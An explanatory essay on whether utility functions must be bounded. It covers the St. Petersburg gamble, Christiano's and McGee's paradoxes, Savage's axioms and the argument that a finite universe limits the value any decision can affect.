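# Does a finite universe make unbounded utility functions irrelevant in practice? The argument and the multiverse objection

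## Utility functions, and what it means for one to be bounded

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. Decision theorists use such functions to describe how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure of the results. Some decision theorists, and many ethicists, think the numbers have no upper limit, so that however good one future is, another could be a thousand times better. That assumption leads expected utility theory into contradictions. One response is that these don't matter in practice because the universe is finite. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* that unless present physics is wrong in specific ways, the value that any decision can affect has a finite upper limit.

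Critics reply that reality may contain infinitely many universes. Sandberg and Manheim restrict their argument to a single universe and grant in a footnote that a multiverse would require a further rule about moral weight to keep values from all being infinite. The other universes may make no difference, since nobody can reach them. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many ways of extending total views of value to infinite worlds let an agent who can affect only a finite region ignore the rest. Whether that helps depends on what a utility function ranks, which might be single universes or everything that exists.

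### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares. Worked examples usually shorten it to something like "wins $100". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that, strictly, the description covers the agent's total fortune, or the entire world in which the agent ends up. The difference hardly matters in a casino, but it matters a great deal in the multiverse dispute because the two sides disagree about how much the description has to include.

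A gamble assigns probabilities to outcomes. The same entry has a lottery with three prizes: a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. Suppose an agent's utility function gives $100 the number 10, $200 the number 14 and $300 the number 17. The expected utility of the lottery is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its probability:

0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.3 × 17 = 12.9

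If the agent gives $170 the number 13, it prefers $170 for certain to the lottery, even though the lottery pays $180 on average. Any action with an uncertain result counts as a gamble, including cracking a possibly rotten egg into an omelette.

On the usual account, utilities are derived from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, gave axioms for preferences among gambles. One axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximises. The function summarises what the agent would choose. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) explains that an outcome's utility measures how much a chance of that outcome adds to the worth of a gamble. An outcome with utility 6 is twice as important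 as one with utility 3, in the sense that a 1/4 chance of the first is as good as a 1/2 chance of the second, if both gambles otherwise yield utility 0.

### Two things called utility

Utilitarians often use "utility" to mean how well a person's life goes. They add this quantity up across people, and a person has some amount of it whether or not their preferences satisfy any axioms. Decision-theoretic utility instead represents the preferences of whoever is ranking the gambles, and it is assigned to whole outcomes.

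A person's utility function can differ from their measure of total welfare. Suppose someone believes that two million happy lives contain exactly twice the welfare of one million. They can have one million happy lives for certain, or a 60% chance of two million and otherwise none. If their utility function equals total welfare, the gamble has the higher expected utility, at 1.2 million compared with 1 million. Someone who takes the certain million has not added up welfare incorrectly, because their utility function rises less steeply than total welfare.

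*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a disagreement over whether there are independent facts about how much better one outcome is than another. Some philosophers think there are. Others, including John Broome, think the phrase "how much better" is at best ambiguous until a theory of choice under risk gives it a meaning. On the first view at least, "welfare has no upper limit" and "the utility function has no upper limit" are separate claims, and inferring one from the other requires a premise about risk.

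### Why the height of a bound means nothing by itself

Multiply every value of a utility function by a positive constant *a*, then add a constant *b*. The expected utility of each gamble becomes *a* times the old figure plus *b*, so the gambles stay in the same order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way: multiply by 9/5 and add 32. One set of preferences therefore has infinitely many utility functions, all equally correct. (This makes trouble for anyone who hopes to add up different people's decision-theoretic utilities. Doubling one person's numbers leaves that person's preferences as they were, and doubles that person's weight in the sum.)

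A function with values between 0 and 1 can thus encode the same preferences as a function with values between 0 and 10^100, so calling the bound on someone's utility "enormous" means nothing by itself. To give the word meaning, they need to specify a ratio of differences, such as the gain from the present state to the best possible one, divided by the gain from the present state to some ordinary improvement. Subtracting cancels the constant *b*, and dividing cancels *a*.

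This ratio determines which gambles the agent will accept. If the best possible gain is 1,000 times an ordinary gain, the agent will give up the ordinary gain for a chance at the best one only when that chance exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the chance is one in a million, the agent will keep the ordinary gain however large the prize is.

Beckstead and Thomas measure value from a fixed baseline. Value is bounded above if there is some payoff *x* and some number *n* such that no finite payoff is more than *n* times as good as *x*. It is unbounded above if, for every *x* and every *n*, some finite payoff is more than *n* times as good as *x*. In the unbounded case, an agent who maximises expected value would give up any certain payoff *x* for a chance *p* of some better payoff, however small *p* is. This follows from setting *n* to 1/*p*. Some payoff *y* is more than *n* times as good as *x*, so a chance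 *p* of getting *y* has a higher expected value than getting *x* for certain. Goodsell states the hypothesis of unbounded utility in nearly the same way, with one's own life as the stake: for every probability, some outcome is important enough to justify giving up one's life for that probability of it.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

Let *n* be the number of happy lives in an outcome, and suppose an agent cares about nothing else.

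The utility function *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of lives, is bounded because its value never reaches 1. No lives give 0, one life gives 0.5, nine give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. Each further life still makes the outcome better, but by less than the one before, so the function is called saturating. With a hard cap, extra lives past some number would add nothing.

The ratio of the best possible gain to an ordinary one depends on where this agent starts. In an empty world, reaching the upper bound is worth only twice as much as adding the first life. In a world of *n* people, it is worth *n* + 2 times as much as adding one more life, so with eight billion people the ratio is about eight billion. A function that seems far too restrictive near zero can therefore still allow very large stakes at larger populations.

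A utility function that simply counts happy lives, *n*, is unbounded. Every outcome still has a finite utility, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay defending bounded functions, illustrates this with paper clips. An agent that valued only paper clips could always improve its ideal world by adding more, and the improvements would never taper off. The essayist reports that imagining better and better human worlds feels different, with each change approaching an optimum. This introspection is weak evidence about very large numbers, which nobody can picture, but it is the right kind of evidence because the question is what somebody wants.

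A utility function can also have a ceiling but no floor. Beckstead and Thomas are more sceptical of a floor than of a ceiling, because an extra year of bad life does not seem less bad when it follows many other bad years.

Blaise Pascal's wager of 1670 assumes that eternal life with God has infinite utility, so any nonzero probability of it outweighs every finite consideration. Ordinary utility functions, even unbounded ones, cannot assign infinite utility to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows why with an example involving $1, $2 and a prize of infinite utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires some gamble between $1 and the infinite prize to be exactly as good as $2. Any positive chance of the prize makes the gamble better than $2, and with no chance of it the gamble is just $1, which is worse, so no probability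 satisfies the axiom.

A utility function that counts happy lives avoids this difficulty. For example, one life, two lives and 10^100 lives satisfy the requirement, because two lives for certain has the same expected utility as a gamble that gives 10^100 lives with probability 1/(10^100 − 1) and one life otherwise. So someone can believe that nothing is infinitely valuable and still have an unbounded utility function.

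### The St. Petersburg gamble

A gamble can have infinite expected utility even if every possible outcome has finite utility. In one such gamble, a player flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player receives a prize worth 2^*n* utils, where a util is one unit on the player's own utility scale.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize in utils | Contribution to expected utility |
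|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| *n* | 1/2^*n* | 2^*n* | 1 |

Each of the infinitely many rows adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum exceeds every finite number. Yet every prize is finite, and the player has a 3/4 chance of winning 4 utils or fewer.

Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1713 version of the problem used money prizes, and it can be solved if utility grows more slowly than money. Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that a sensible person gets no more out of twenty million coins than out of ten million, which makes the expected utility finite. He also tried a utility that grows as the square root of the sum won, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm. Both of those functions are unbounded, and Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the paradox returns for any such function if the prizes rise fast enough to make up for the slower growth.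 Stating the prizes directly in utils has the same effect.

The prizes can rise that far only if the utility function has no upper limit. Then for every *n* some outcome is worth at least 2^*n* utils, so every row of the table can be filled, whereas under a bounded function the required prizes eventually exceed the bound. For the agent with utility *n*/(*n* + 1), a version of the gamble that pays 2 happy lives, then 4, then 8, and so on has an expected utility of about 0.76. That agent prefers the gamble to three lives for certain (0.75) but prefers four lives for certain (0.8) to the gamble. An agent whose utility equals the number of happy lives would prefer the gamble to any certain number of lives, and so would rank the gamble above every result the gamble could produce. The contradictions in expected utility theory start from gambles of this sort.

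Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, objected in 1983 that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg gamble is a liar, because nobody has an indefinitely large bank. His objection resembles the later argument from a finite universe. Defenders of the gamble can answer that the prizes need not be money. Robert Aumann had suggested in 1977 that they might be religious or aesthetic experiences. This answer works against a shortage of money but less well against a shortage of matter, energy and time, which experiences presumably also need.

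### Why some ethicists want no bound

Total utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare. Doubling a population of equally happy people doubles the total, and the theory sets no limit on the population size for which this holds. If total utilitarians also maximise expected total welfare, their utility function is total welfare, which has no upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas say that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism, which include maximising the expected total, lead to taking arbitrarily long odds on the creation of enough good lives. Goodsell also thinks that many plausible ethical theories imply unbounded utility.

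The rule for risk is essential here. A theorist could rank outcomes known for certain by total welfare and use *n*/(*n* + 1) for gambles, since the two agree on which of any two populations is better. But using *n*/(*n* + 1) for gambles lets people whom nobody can affect influence what one ought to do, an objection that Beckstead and Thomas press against bounded views. Suppose one option creates a single happy life for certain, and the other has a 50% chance of creating three and otherwise creates none. In an otherwise empty world, the certain life scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. If a hundred happy people already live in a distant galaxy, unaffected by either option, the certain life scores 0.99020 and the gamble 0.99024, so the gamble is better. A total utilitarian who counts lives one for one picks the gamble whether or not the distant people exist.

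Goodsell distinguishes two ways of denying that a gamble's payoffs could be unbounded in utility. Savage put a finite limit on the utility of any outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Jeffrey, allowed outcomes of any utility but ruled out any single gamble whose payoffs grow without limit. A total utilitarian gives up less by accepting the argument from a finite universe than by accepting Savage's limit, because they can still give each additional happy life the same value, with physics determining the maximum number of lives. If no more than *N* happy lives could ever exist, the count is bounded over the outcomes that can actually happen, and the best of them is worth *N* times a single life.

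## Why unbounded utilities clash with expected utility theory

Suppose a player flips a fair coin. Heads lets them play the St. Petersburg gamble, which has infinite expected utility, and tails gives them nothing. A second flip is identical except that tails gives 100,000 utils. The second flip is plainly better, since it is just as good on heads and better on tails. But both flips have infinite expected utility, because half of an infinite expectation is still infinite and adding half of 100,000 doesn't change it. An agent who ranks gambles by expected utility alone is therefore indifferent between them.

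*Surreal Decisions* (2021) describes three similar gambles. Each offers an even chance of something infinitely good, and the other outcome is 0, a gain of 10,000 or a loss of 10,000. All three gambles get the same value. This breaks the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which says that if B is better than A, then a chance of B is better than the same chance of A when the rest of the gamble is the same.

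The problem may be that the symbol ∞ doesn't distinguish larger infinite expectations from smaller ones. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) replaces it with the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes. If ω is one of these infinite numbers, the St. Petersburg gamble is worth log₂(ω), and a chance *p* of playing it is worth *p* times as much. The second coin flip is then worth 50,000 utils more than the first, as it should be. However, the continuity axiom fails under this approach, for the same reason that it fails for Pascal's infinite prize.

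In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, derived a contradiction from unbounded utilities without assigning numbers to gambles, so using a richer set of numbers can't remove it.

### Christiano's proof

Christiano starts with only a preference relation, where "A < B" means that the agent prefers gamble B to gamble A. An outcome counts as a gamble that yields it for certain, and ½A + ½B is an even chance of A or B. He then imposes three conditions.

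- Antisymmetry: the agent never has both A < B and B < A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. In terms of preferences, X₁ is better than X₀, and the agent would give up any outcome in the sequence for an even chance of the next one, with X₀ as the consolation prize. So X₁ < ½X₀ + ½X₂, then X₂ < ½X₀ + ½X₄, and so on. Also X₀ < ½X₀ + ½X₁.
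- Dominance: take two lists of gambles, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …, and one list of probabilities that add up to 1. If the agent prefers each B to the A in the same place, it prefers the mixture of the Bs to the mixture of the As.

Now consider this gamble:

X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Suppose an agent counts happy lives. The baseline is no lives, and the first outcomes in the sequence are 1, 3, 9 and 27 lives. Each row below describes a swap offered to the agent.

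| Probability of this row | Before the swap | After the swap | Expected lives before | Expected lives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 lives | even chance of 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 life | even chance of 0 or 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 lives | even chance of 0 or 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 lives | even chance of 0 or 27 | 9 | 13.5 |

The agent likes every swap, and the rows continue forever in the same way. By dominance, it prefers the whole "after" column to the whole "before" column. But the two columns are the same gamble. Before the swaps, the chance of one life is 1/4, and afterwards it is half of 1/2, which is also 1/4. The chance of three lives is 1/8 before and half of 1/4 afterwards. The chance of no lives is 1/2 before, and afterwards it is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which again adds up to 1/2. In symbols:

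X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …
 < ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …
 = X∞

So the agent prefers X∞ to itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

The lives in the table are only an illustration. The proof doesn't require a utility function, because Christiano defines "more than twice as good" by what the agent would trade. It also doesn't require a complete ranking, so the agent may have no view about any pair of gambles that the proof leaves out. It doesn't require transitivity either, because Christiano reaches the contradiction by applying dominance once. Hyperreals therefore don't help, since any system of numbers for ranking gambles produces some relation <, and no relation satisfies all three conditions.

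An agent with the bounded utility function *n*/(*n* + 1) avoids the problem at the second row. One life has utility 0.5, so an outcome more than twice as good would need a utility above 1, but the function is always below 1.

### When utilities are unbounded in both directions

A defender of unbounded utility could give up dominance for infinitely good gambles and say that no two of them are comparable. Christiano's stronger result rules out this reply for anyone who thinks outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Most total utilitarians think this, since they count suffering as negative welfare and set no limit on how much there could be.

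He replaces dominance with a weaker principle. If every gamble in a mixture is better than some outcome X, the mixture must be better than X, and if every gamble is worse, the mixture must be worse. The agent then only has to compare a gamble to an ordinary outcome, rather than compare two infinite gambles.

Suppose the status quo has utility 0 and a gamble pays +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Given that one of the first two payoffs occurs, +1 has probability 2/3 and −3 has probability 1/3, for an expected utility of −1/3. In the same way, the next pair, +9 and −27, has an expected utility of −3, and the pair after that, +81 and −243, has an expected utility of −27. The whole gamble is a mixture of gambles that are each worse than the status quo, so it is worse than the status quo.

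We can also leave +1 by itself and start pairing from −3. The pair −3 and +9 has an expected utility of +1, and the pair −27 and +81 has +9. Every part is now better than the status quo, so the whole gamble is too, even though only the grouping has changed.

In a follow-up, Christiano weakened the requirement again, so that a mixture of gambles each at least as good as X need only be at least as good as X. Together with transitivity, this still leads to a contradiction. Rejecting even this weaker requirement is hard to reconcile with using probabilities to make decisions, because the agent would turn down a gamble whose outcomes can be grouped so that, whichever group occurs, the remaining gamble is an improvement.

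### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee had used a similar regrouping in 1999 to construct a series of bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne retell his example in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) with a man called Ivan, who tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails. The stakes below are in utils.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the coin never lands tails | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1.5 |
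| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 9 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 21 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 45 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

If neither condition occurs, the bet is cancelled. Each new loss is twice the previous loss plus 2, and each new gain is twice the previous gain plus 3. Every bet is favourable. The first has almost no chance of losing, because the coin has no chance of landing heads forever. In each later bet, the gain is half as likely as the loss but more than twice as large.

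Someone who accepts all the bets loses 1 util for certain, even though the expected gains of the separate bets add up to +2. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 2, they win 9 on bet 2 and lose 10 on bet 3. If it comes on toss 3, they win 21 and lose 22.

McGee concluded that utility functions should be bounded. *Trust in Bayes*, an essay replying to him, points out that his argument does not depend on utility being proportional to money or lives.

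The usual reply is that McGee's result is a known fact about infinite sums. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − …. Grouped as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + …, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which rises without limit. Grouped as −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + …, it falls without limit. The right conclusion is that some series do not converge and cannot be regrouped freely, not that there must be a largest integer.

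McGee's bets need a slightly more careful version of this reply, because the expected gains in the last column converge to 2. But the sizes of the gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, add up to infinity. Adding the probability-weighted gains and losses bet by bet can therefore give a different total from adding them toss by toss. If an agent's total utility always stays between fixed limits, the two totals agree, so a bound blocks McGee's construction.

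Arntzenius and colleagues accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion that utility must be bounded. In their view, a person offered all the bets at once should compare whole sets of bets. Accepting the first three is better than accepting none, which is better than accepting all of them. With the first three, the player loses 1 if the first tails comes on toss 1 or 2, wins 21 if it comes on toss 3, and otherwise breaks even, for an expected gain of 1.875. Adding a fourth bet is better still, and no set of bets is best.

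They also argue that the puzzle has little to do with unbounded utility. In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve she may take as many as she likes, but taking infinitely many will get her expelled from the Garden. For each piece, taking it is better than leaving it, whatever she does about the others. If she therefore takes every piece, she is expelled. The apple and the Garden have only bounded value, so banning unbounded utility would not prevent this outcome.

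This answers McGee well, since his agent loses only after accepting infinitely many bets, but it does not answer Christiano, whose agent faces a single gamble. McGee himself granted that mortals never face an infinite series of bets, though he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices.

### A sure loss in two choices

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that an agent with unbounded utility can suffer a sure loss after only two choices. In their example, Lin values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same odds, and to add $100. The round trip costs $50, so Lin would end up with an equally good ticket and an extra $50, and she goes.

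On the doorstep, Lin reads that the stranger's coin has already been tossed and the ticket is worth $16. She is now being offered $116 for a ticket she values above any finite sum, so she keeps her ticket and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever the stranger's ticket was worth, because it was bound to pay some finite amount. She could therefore have known in advance that she would end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

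Lin loses money even if she plans ahead. In a variant, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her how her ticket turned out, and then offer to exchange it for the other ticket for $100. Lin knows she will accept after hearing any finite result, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could have listened and kept her ticket without paying anything.

Savage's sure-thing principle says that if an agent prefers the same option in each of several cases, and one of those cases must hold, the agent should prefer that option overall. Savage stated it for finitely many cases. Lin violates the version that allows infinitely many, because she prefers her own ticket for every possible result of the stranger's game and prefers the stranger's ticket for every possible result of her own. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting the finite principle support the infinite one equally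 well. An agent that follows it does not choose plans that are certain to do worse than an available alternative, does not pay to stay ignorant, and can take advice from a friend who shares its values and knows more.

Arntzenius and colleagues defend agents in Lin's position by arguing that each of her choices was rational when she made it, and that she lost only because she could not bind herself to a plan. Russell and Isaacs respond that the same defence would cover someone who breaks the finite principle. That principle is one of the supports of expected utility theory, so anyone who uses the defence to save unbounded utility loses much of the reason for maximising expected utility.

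They also give a proof even shorter than Christiano's. The St. Petersburg gamble is a mixture of its outcomes, and it is better than each of them. If we replace each outcome with a fresh copy of the gamble, every replacement is an improvement, so the result should be better than the original. But a mixture of copies of a gamble is that same gamble, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

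The infinite principle doesn't quite require utilities to be bounded. Russell and Isaacs prove that, for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking, it rules out exactly the preferences that break the finite principle or contain an endless sequence of gambles each at least twice as good as the last. It allows an agent to think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that any extra chance of the aquarium outweighs any chance of the park. Representing such an agent's preferences requires a list of bounded numbers for each outcome instead of a single number, with later entries used only to break ties. A total utilitarian still violates the principle, because repeatedly doubling the number of happy lives produces the kind of endless sequence it forbids.

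Still, Russell and Isaacs end by saying they are not sure what to think. McGee had argued that if utility is bounded, a person should trade a thousand years of happiness starting at some future date for a chocolate bar today. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, provided the number of extra years is large enough. Methuselah's preferences look reasonable, yet they imply unbounded utility, which leads to Lin's troubles, so anyone who finds both the infinite principle and Methuselah convincing has to give up something they find convincing.

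### What the foundational theorems cover

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits agents with unbounded utility, despite these problems, because in its usual form it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that an agent can satisfy every axiom and still fail to maximise expected utility when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that rational agents maximise expected utility in those cases too, an assumption the essay calls the "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis".

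Savage's theory does extend to infinite gambles, through an axiom he labelled P7. Roughly, P7 requires that an agent who likes one gamble at least as much as every outcome another gamble could produce also likes the first gamble at least as much as the second. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". Without P7, Savage's axioms, much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, guarantee a utility function that works only for finite gambles.

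Together with Savage's other axioms, P7 implies that utility is bounded. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a proof of this after Savage had set out the axioms. In comments on *Utility need not be bounded*, its author says that Savage did not at first know this. The two coin flips at the start of this section show the idea of the proof. Each flip has infinite expected utility, so it is better than any single outcome of the other, which has only finite utility. By P7, each flip is then at least as good as the other, so the agent is indifferent between them. But the flips differ only on tails, where the second gives 100,000 more utils, and Savage's other axioms require the agent to prefer the second. An agent with unbounded utility can construct such flips, so it cannot satisfy all the axioms.

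The clash also depends on two other features of Savage's framework. As *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) explains, there must be an infinite list of mutually exclusive events that each have some probability, and the agent must rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to events. Without the second requirement, the St. Petersburg gamble might not be among the options. Several proposals for keeping unbounded utility begin by rejecting that requirement.

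### What it costs to keep unbounded utility

The most direct proposal is to allow only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Utility can then be unbounded across gambles while each gamble's expected utility stays finite. Christiano objects that gambles can contain other gambles. Suppose a person might face any of infinitely many decisions in life, each with only a few possible results. Their parents, deciding how to raise them, were already choosing among gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Excluding such gambles means saying that the parents were somehow certain that all but finitely many of those decisions would never arise.

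*Utility need not be bounded* proposes a less drastic restriction. It rewrites Savage's axioms so that the agent does not have to rank every conceivable gamble, and compares this with integration in mathematics. Mathematicians accept that some functions, such as the sine function over the whole number line, have no integral, and they do not conclude that the real numbers must be bounded. Under the revised axioms, the ordinary St. Petersburg gamble has a kind of second-class status, and a version in which every second prize is a loss is not ranked at all. Every preference ordering that satisfied Savage's axioms also satisfies the new ones.

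This weakens the argument that utility must be bounded because Savage's axioms imply it. But a commenter objects that some people still give a small probability to being offered one of the excluded gambles, and they can say what they would choose. The commenter compares the proposal to a voting system that gets around Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem only by not applying to the elections that would cause trouble. The author replies that preferences over the excluded gambles can't satisfy Savage's axioms either. That is true of an unbounded agent's preferences, but a bounded agent can rank all of these gambles without contradiction.

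Another way to restrict the gambles is to require probabilities to fall faster than utilities rise. In an example from the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, each planet in the universe is worth 1 util and the probability that there are exactly *n* planets is 1/2^*n*. Utility has no upper limit, but the expected utility is 2 utils. If a casino offered planets as prizes, its claims about the larger prizes would almost certainly be lies.

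Mixing finitely many gambles of this well-behaved kind always produces another gamble with a finite expectation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms only ever mix finitely many gambles, so they hold here. The trouble comes from mixing infinitely many. Each prize in the St. Petersburg gamble has finite utility, but combining all of them produces a gamble with infinite expectation. Denying that infinitely many gambles can always be mixed therefore blocks Christiano's proof and leaves most of decision theory intact.

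The proposal restricts what the agent can believe. Somebody who gives probability 1/2 to one hypothesis, 1/4 to the next, 1/8 to the one after that, and so on already holds an infinite mixture, whether or not the theory allows it. The proposal works only if very large prizes are always unlikely enough, which looks more like a hope about the evidence than a rule of rationality. A theorem by Peter de Blanc is evidence against this condition for agents that give every computable hypothesis some probability.

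An agent could instead accept all the gambles and leave some pairs of them unranked. Arntzenius and colleagues do this with the set of McGee's odd-numbered bets, whose expected value would be 3/2 − 10/4 + 21/8 − 46/16 + 93/32 and so on. The terms alternate in sign and do not shrink towards zero, so the sum does not converge. They see nothing embarrassing about a theory that gives no verdict where intuitively there is none.

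That seems right for the odd-numbered bets but wrong for the two coin flips, where the verdict is obvious. If one option gives a 99% chance of the St. Petersburg gamble and a 1% chance of a billion years of torture, and another reverses those percentages, an agent that treats all infinitely good gambles as incomparable has no preference between them. If every option in ordinary life has a tiny chance of leading to a St. Petersburg gamble, the agent can't rank any of them.

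Stochastic dominance recovers many of the obvious verdicts without using expected utility. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. The coin flip with 100,000 utils on tails dominates the flip with nothing on tails, and the St. Petersburg gamble dominates a half chance of playing it. Since the rule depends only on the probability of each outcome, regrouping a gamble never makes it better or worse.

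On its own, though, the rule settles very few everyday choices. For example, it does not rank one happy life for certain against a 99% chance of a billion happy lives. The certain option is more likely to produce at least one life, and the gamble is more likely to produce at least two, so neither dominates. An agent can also use expected utility to rank ordinary gambles like this one, but it then has to reject Christiano's dominance condition for infinite mixtures and is exposed to the losses that Lin suffered.

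Total utilitarians face a further difficulty because they accept two principles that together conflict with stochastic dominance, as Russell proves in *On two arguments for fanaticism*. The first, separability, is that people whom a choice does not affect should make no difference to which option is better. The second is that making things worse nearby can always be compensated by making them sufficiently better far away. Goodsell proved that stochastic dominance also conflicts with the combination of impartiality and the principle that two gambles are equally good if they offer each possible person the same prospects.

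Beckstead and Thomas objected to bounded utility because it implies that a hundred people in a distant galaxy could alter what someone ought to do here. But if a defender of unbounded utility keeps stochastic dominance and the compensation principle, Russell's theorem implies that people unaffected by a choice will sometimes alter what someone ought to do under unbounded utility too.

Christiano thought that someone committed to utilities unbounded in both directions would do best to give up something more basic, the use of probabilities to represent uncertainty. They would still have preferences about uncertain situations but would need another way to describe them. So far he has offered this as a direction to explore and has not worked out a replacement.

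### The need for infinitely many outcomes

All these contradictions require infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose at most nine happy lives could exist. In the table of swaps, the agent would still exchange no lives for an even chance of one, one life for an even chance of three, and three for an even chance of nine, but it would have nothing to exchange nine lives for. So the last row would stay the same, and the two columns would no longer match. Dominance would then show only, and correctly, that one gamble is better than a different one.

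McGee's bets fail to produce a sure loss for the same reason. If the prizes had to stop after bet 3, the player would keep the 21 utils won on toss 3, because no bet 4 would take 22 away. Stopping the St. Petersburg gamble after *k* tosses gives it an expected utility of *k*, which is finite and could be a fair price. Fishburn's theorem requires gambles built from an infinite list of events, with outcomes of ever higher utility attached to them.

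With finitely many outcomes, one is the best and one is the worst, so even an agent that values each additional happy life equally has a bounded utility function and can satisfy all the axioms.

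## The argument that a finite universe limits value

### From a finite bank to a finite universe

Jeffrey's objection that no bank is indefinitely large resembles ones that Buffon and Fontaine raised in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Limiting the bank drastically lowers the value of the game. Suppose the prizes are in dollars instead of utils, and the bank holds $1,024. Each of the first ten tosses contributes $1 to the expected payout. There is a 1/1,024 chance that the game lasts longer and empties the bank, which contributes one more dollar, so a ticket is worth $11 on average. If the bank held $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, the ticket would be worth about $47.

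Defenders of the gamble reply that the winnings are always finite, so the bank could toss the coin first and raise the money afterwards. A central bank could hand the player a blank cheque. Jeffrey answered that such payouts would cause inflation, and that the extra dollars would then buy so little that the game's expected utility would be finite. Brito objected in 1975 that the tosses take time and the player will eventually die. But a single dart thrown at a line could replace all the tosses. Landing in the first half would count as heads on toss 1, landing in the next quarter as heads on toss 2, and so on.

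Limits on matter and information are harder to get around than limits on money, because a central bank can print dollars but not energy. The dart doesn't help much either, because telling toss 1,000 from toss 1,001 means measuring its position to about one part in 2^1000, and each doubling of precision takes another bit of information. Physical limits are a weaker reply to Hájek and Smithson's 2012 point that the expected utility is infinite again if a player gives any nonzero probability to the bank's being able to pay.

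One reader answered Christiano's proof with an argument from physics. Multiplying the greatest possible density of data storage by the volume of space and time that a person can still influence before the universe runs down gives a finite number. There are therefore finitely many outcomes, but Christiano's contradiction needs infinitely many. Since storage density is measured in bits per unit of space, the argument also needs a limit on how often the stored bits can change, which the reader left out. Physical law implies such a limit, and Sandberg and Manheim develop the argument at length.

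### The premises

Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Only what a decision can affect counts towards the value at stake in it.
2. The part of the universe that a decision can affect contains a finite amount of space, matter and energy, and remains open to influence for a finite time.
3. A finite amount of matter and energy in a finite space has finitely many distinguishable states.
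4. Value depends on those states.
5. So the value at stake in any decision is finite.

For a total utilitarian, the argument depends on the time limit in the second premise. In a world with only two possible states, one happy and one empty, total happiness would have no limit if the happy state could last forever. If the number of states and the time are both finite, there are finitely many possible histories, and if each has a finite value, one of those values is the highest.

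Sandberg and Manheim intend the fourth premise to cover most views about what value is. If value is an objective feature of the world, it varies only when the physical world varies. If it depends on what people care about, it depends on physical brains, which can hold only a limited number of different opinions. Someone who thinks value could change while every particle stayed the same would reject the premise. Sandberg and Manheim reply that such value would have no connection with any decision.

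The conclusion is that value has a maximum, but that maximum could be any finite size. In a world with three possible states, for example, the values could be 0, 1 and 10^1000. Sandberg and Manheim also argue that an agent has to represent values in order to compare them, and that a memory of *N* bits can hold only 2^*N* different numbers. This limits how many values the agent can tell apart, but not how large they can be, because a short formula can represent an enormous number. They reply that a compact notation for huge numbers can't store some smaller ones exactly. That is true, but it doesn't reduce the largest number the agent can represent.

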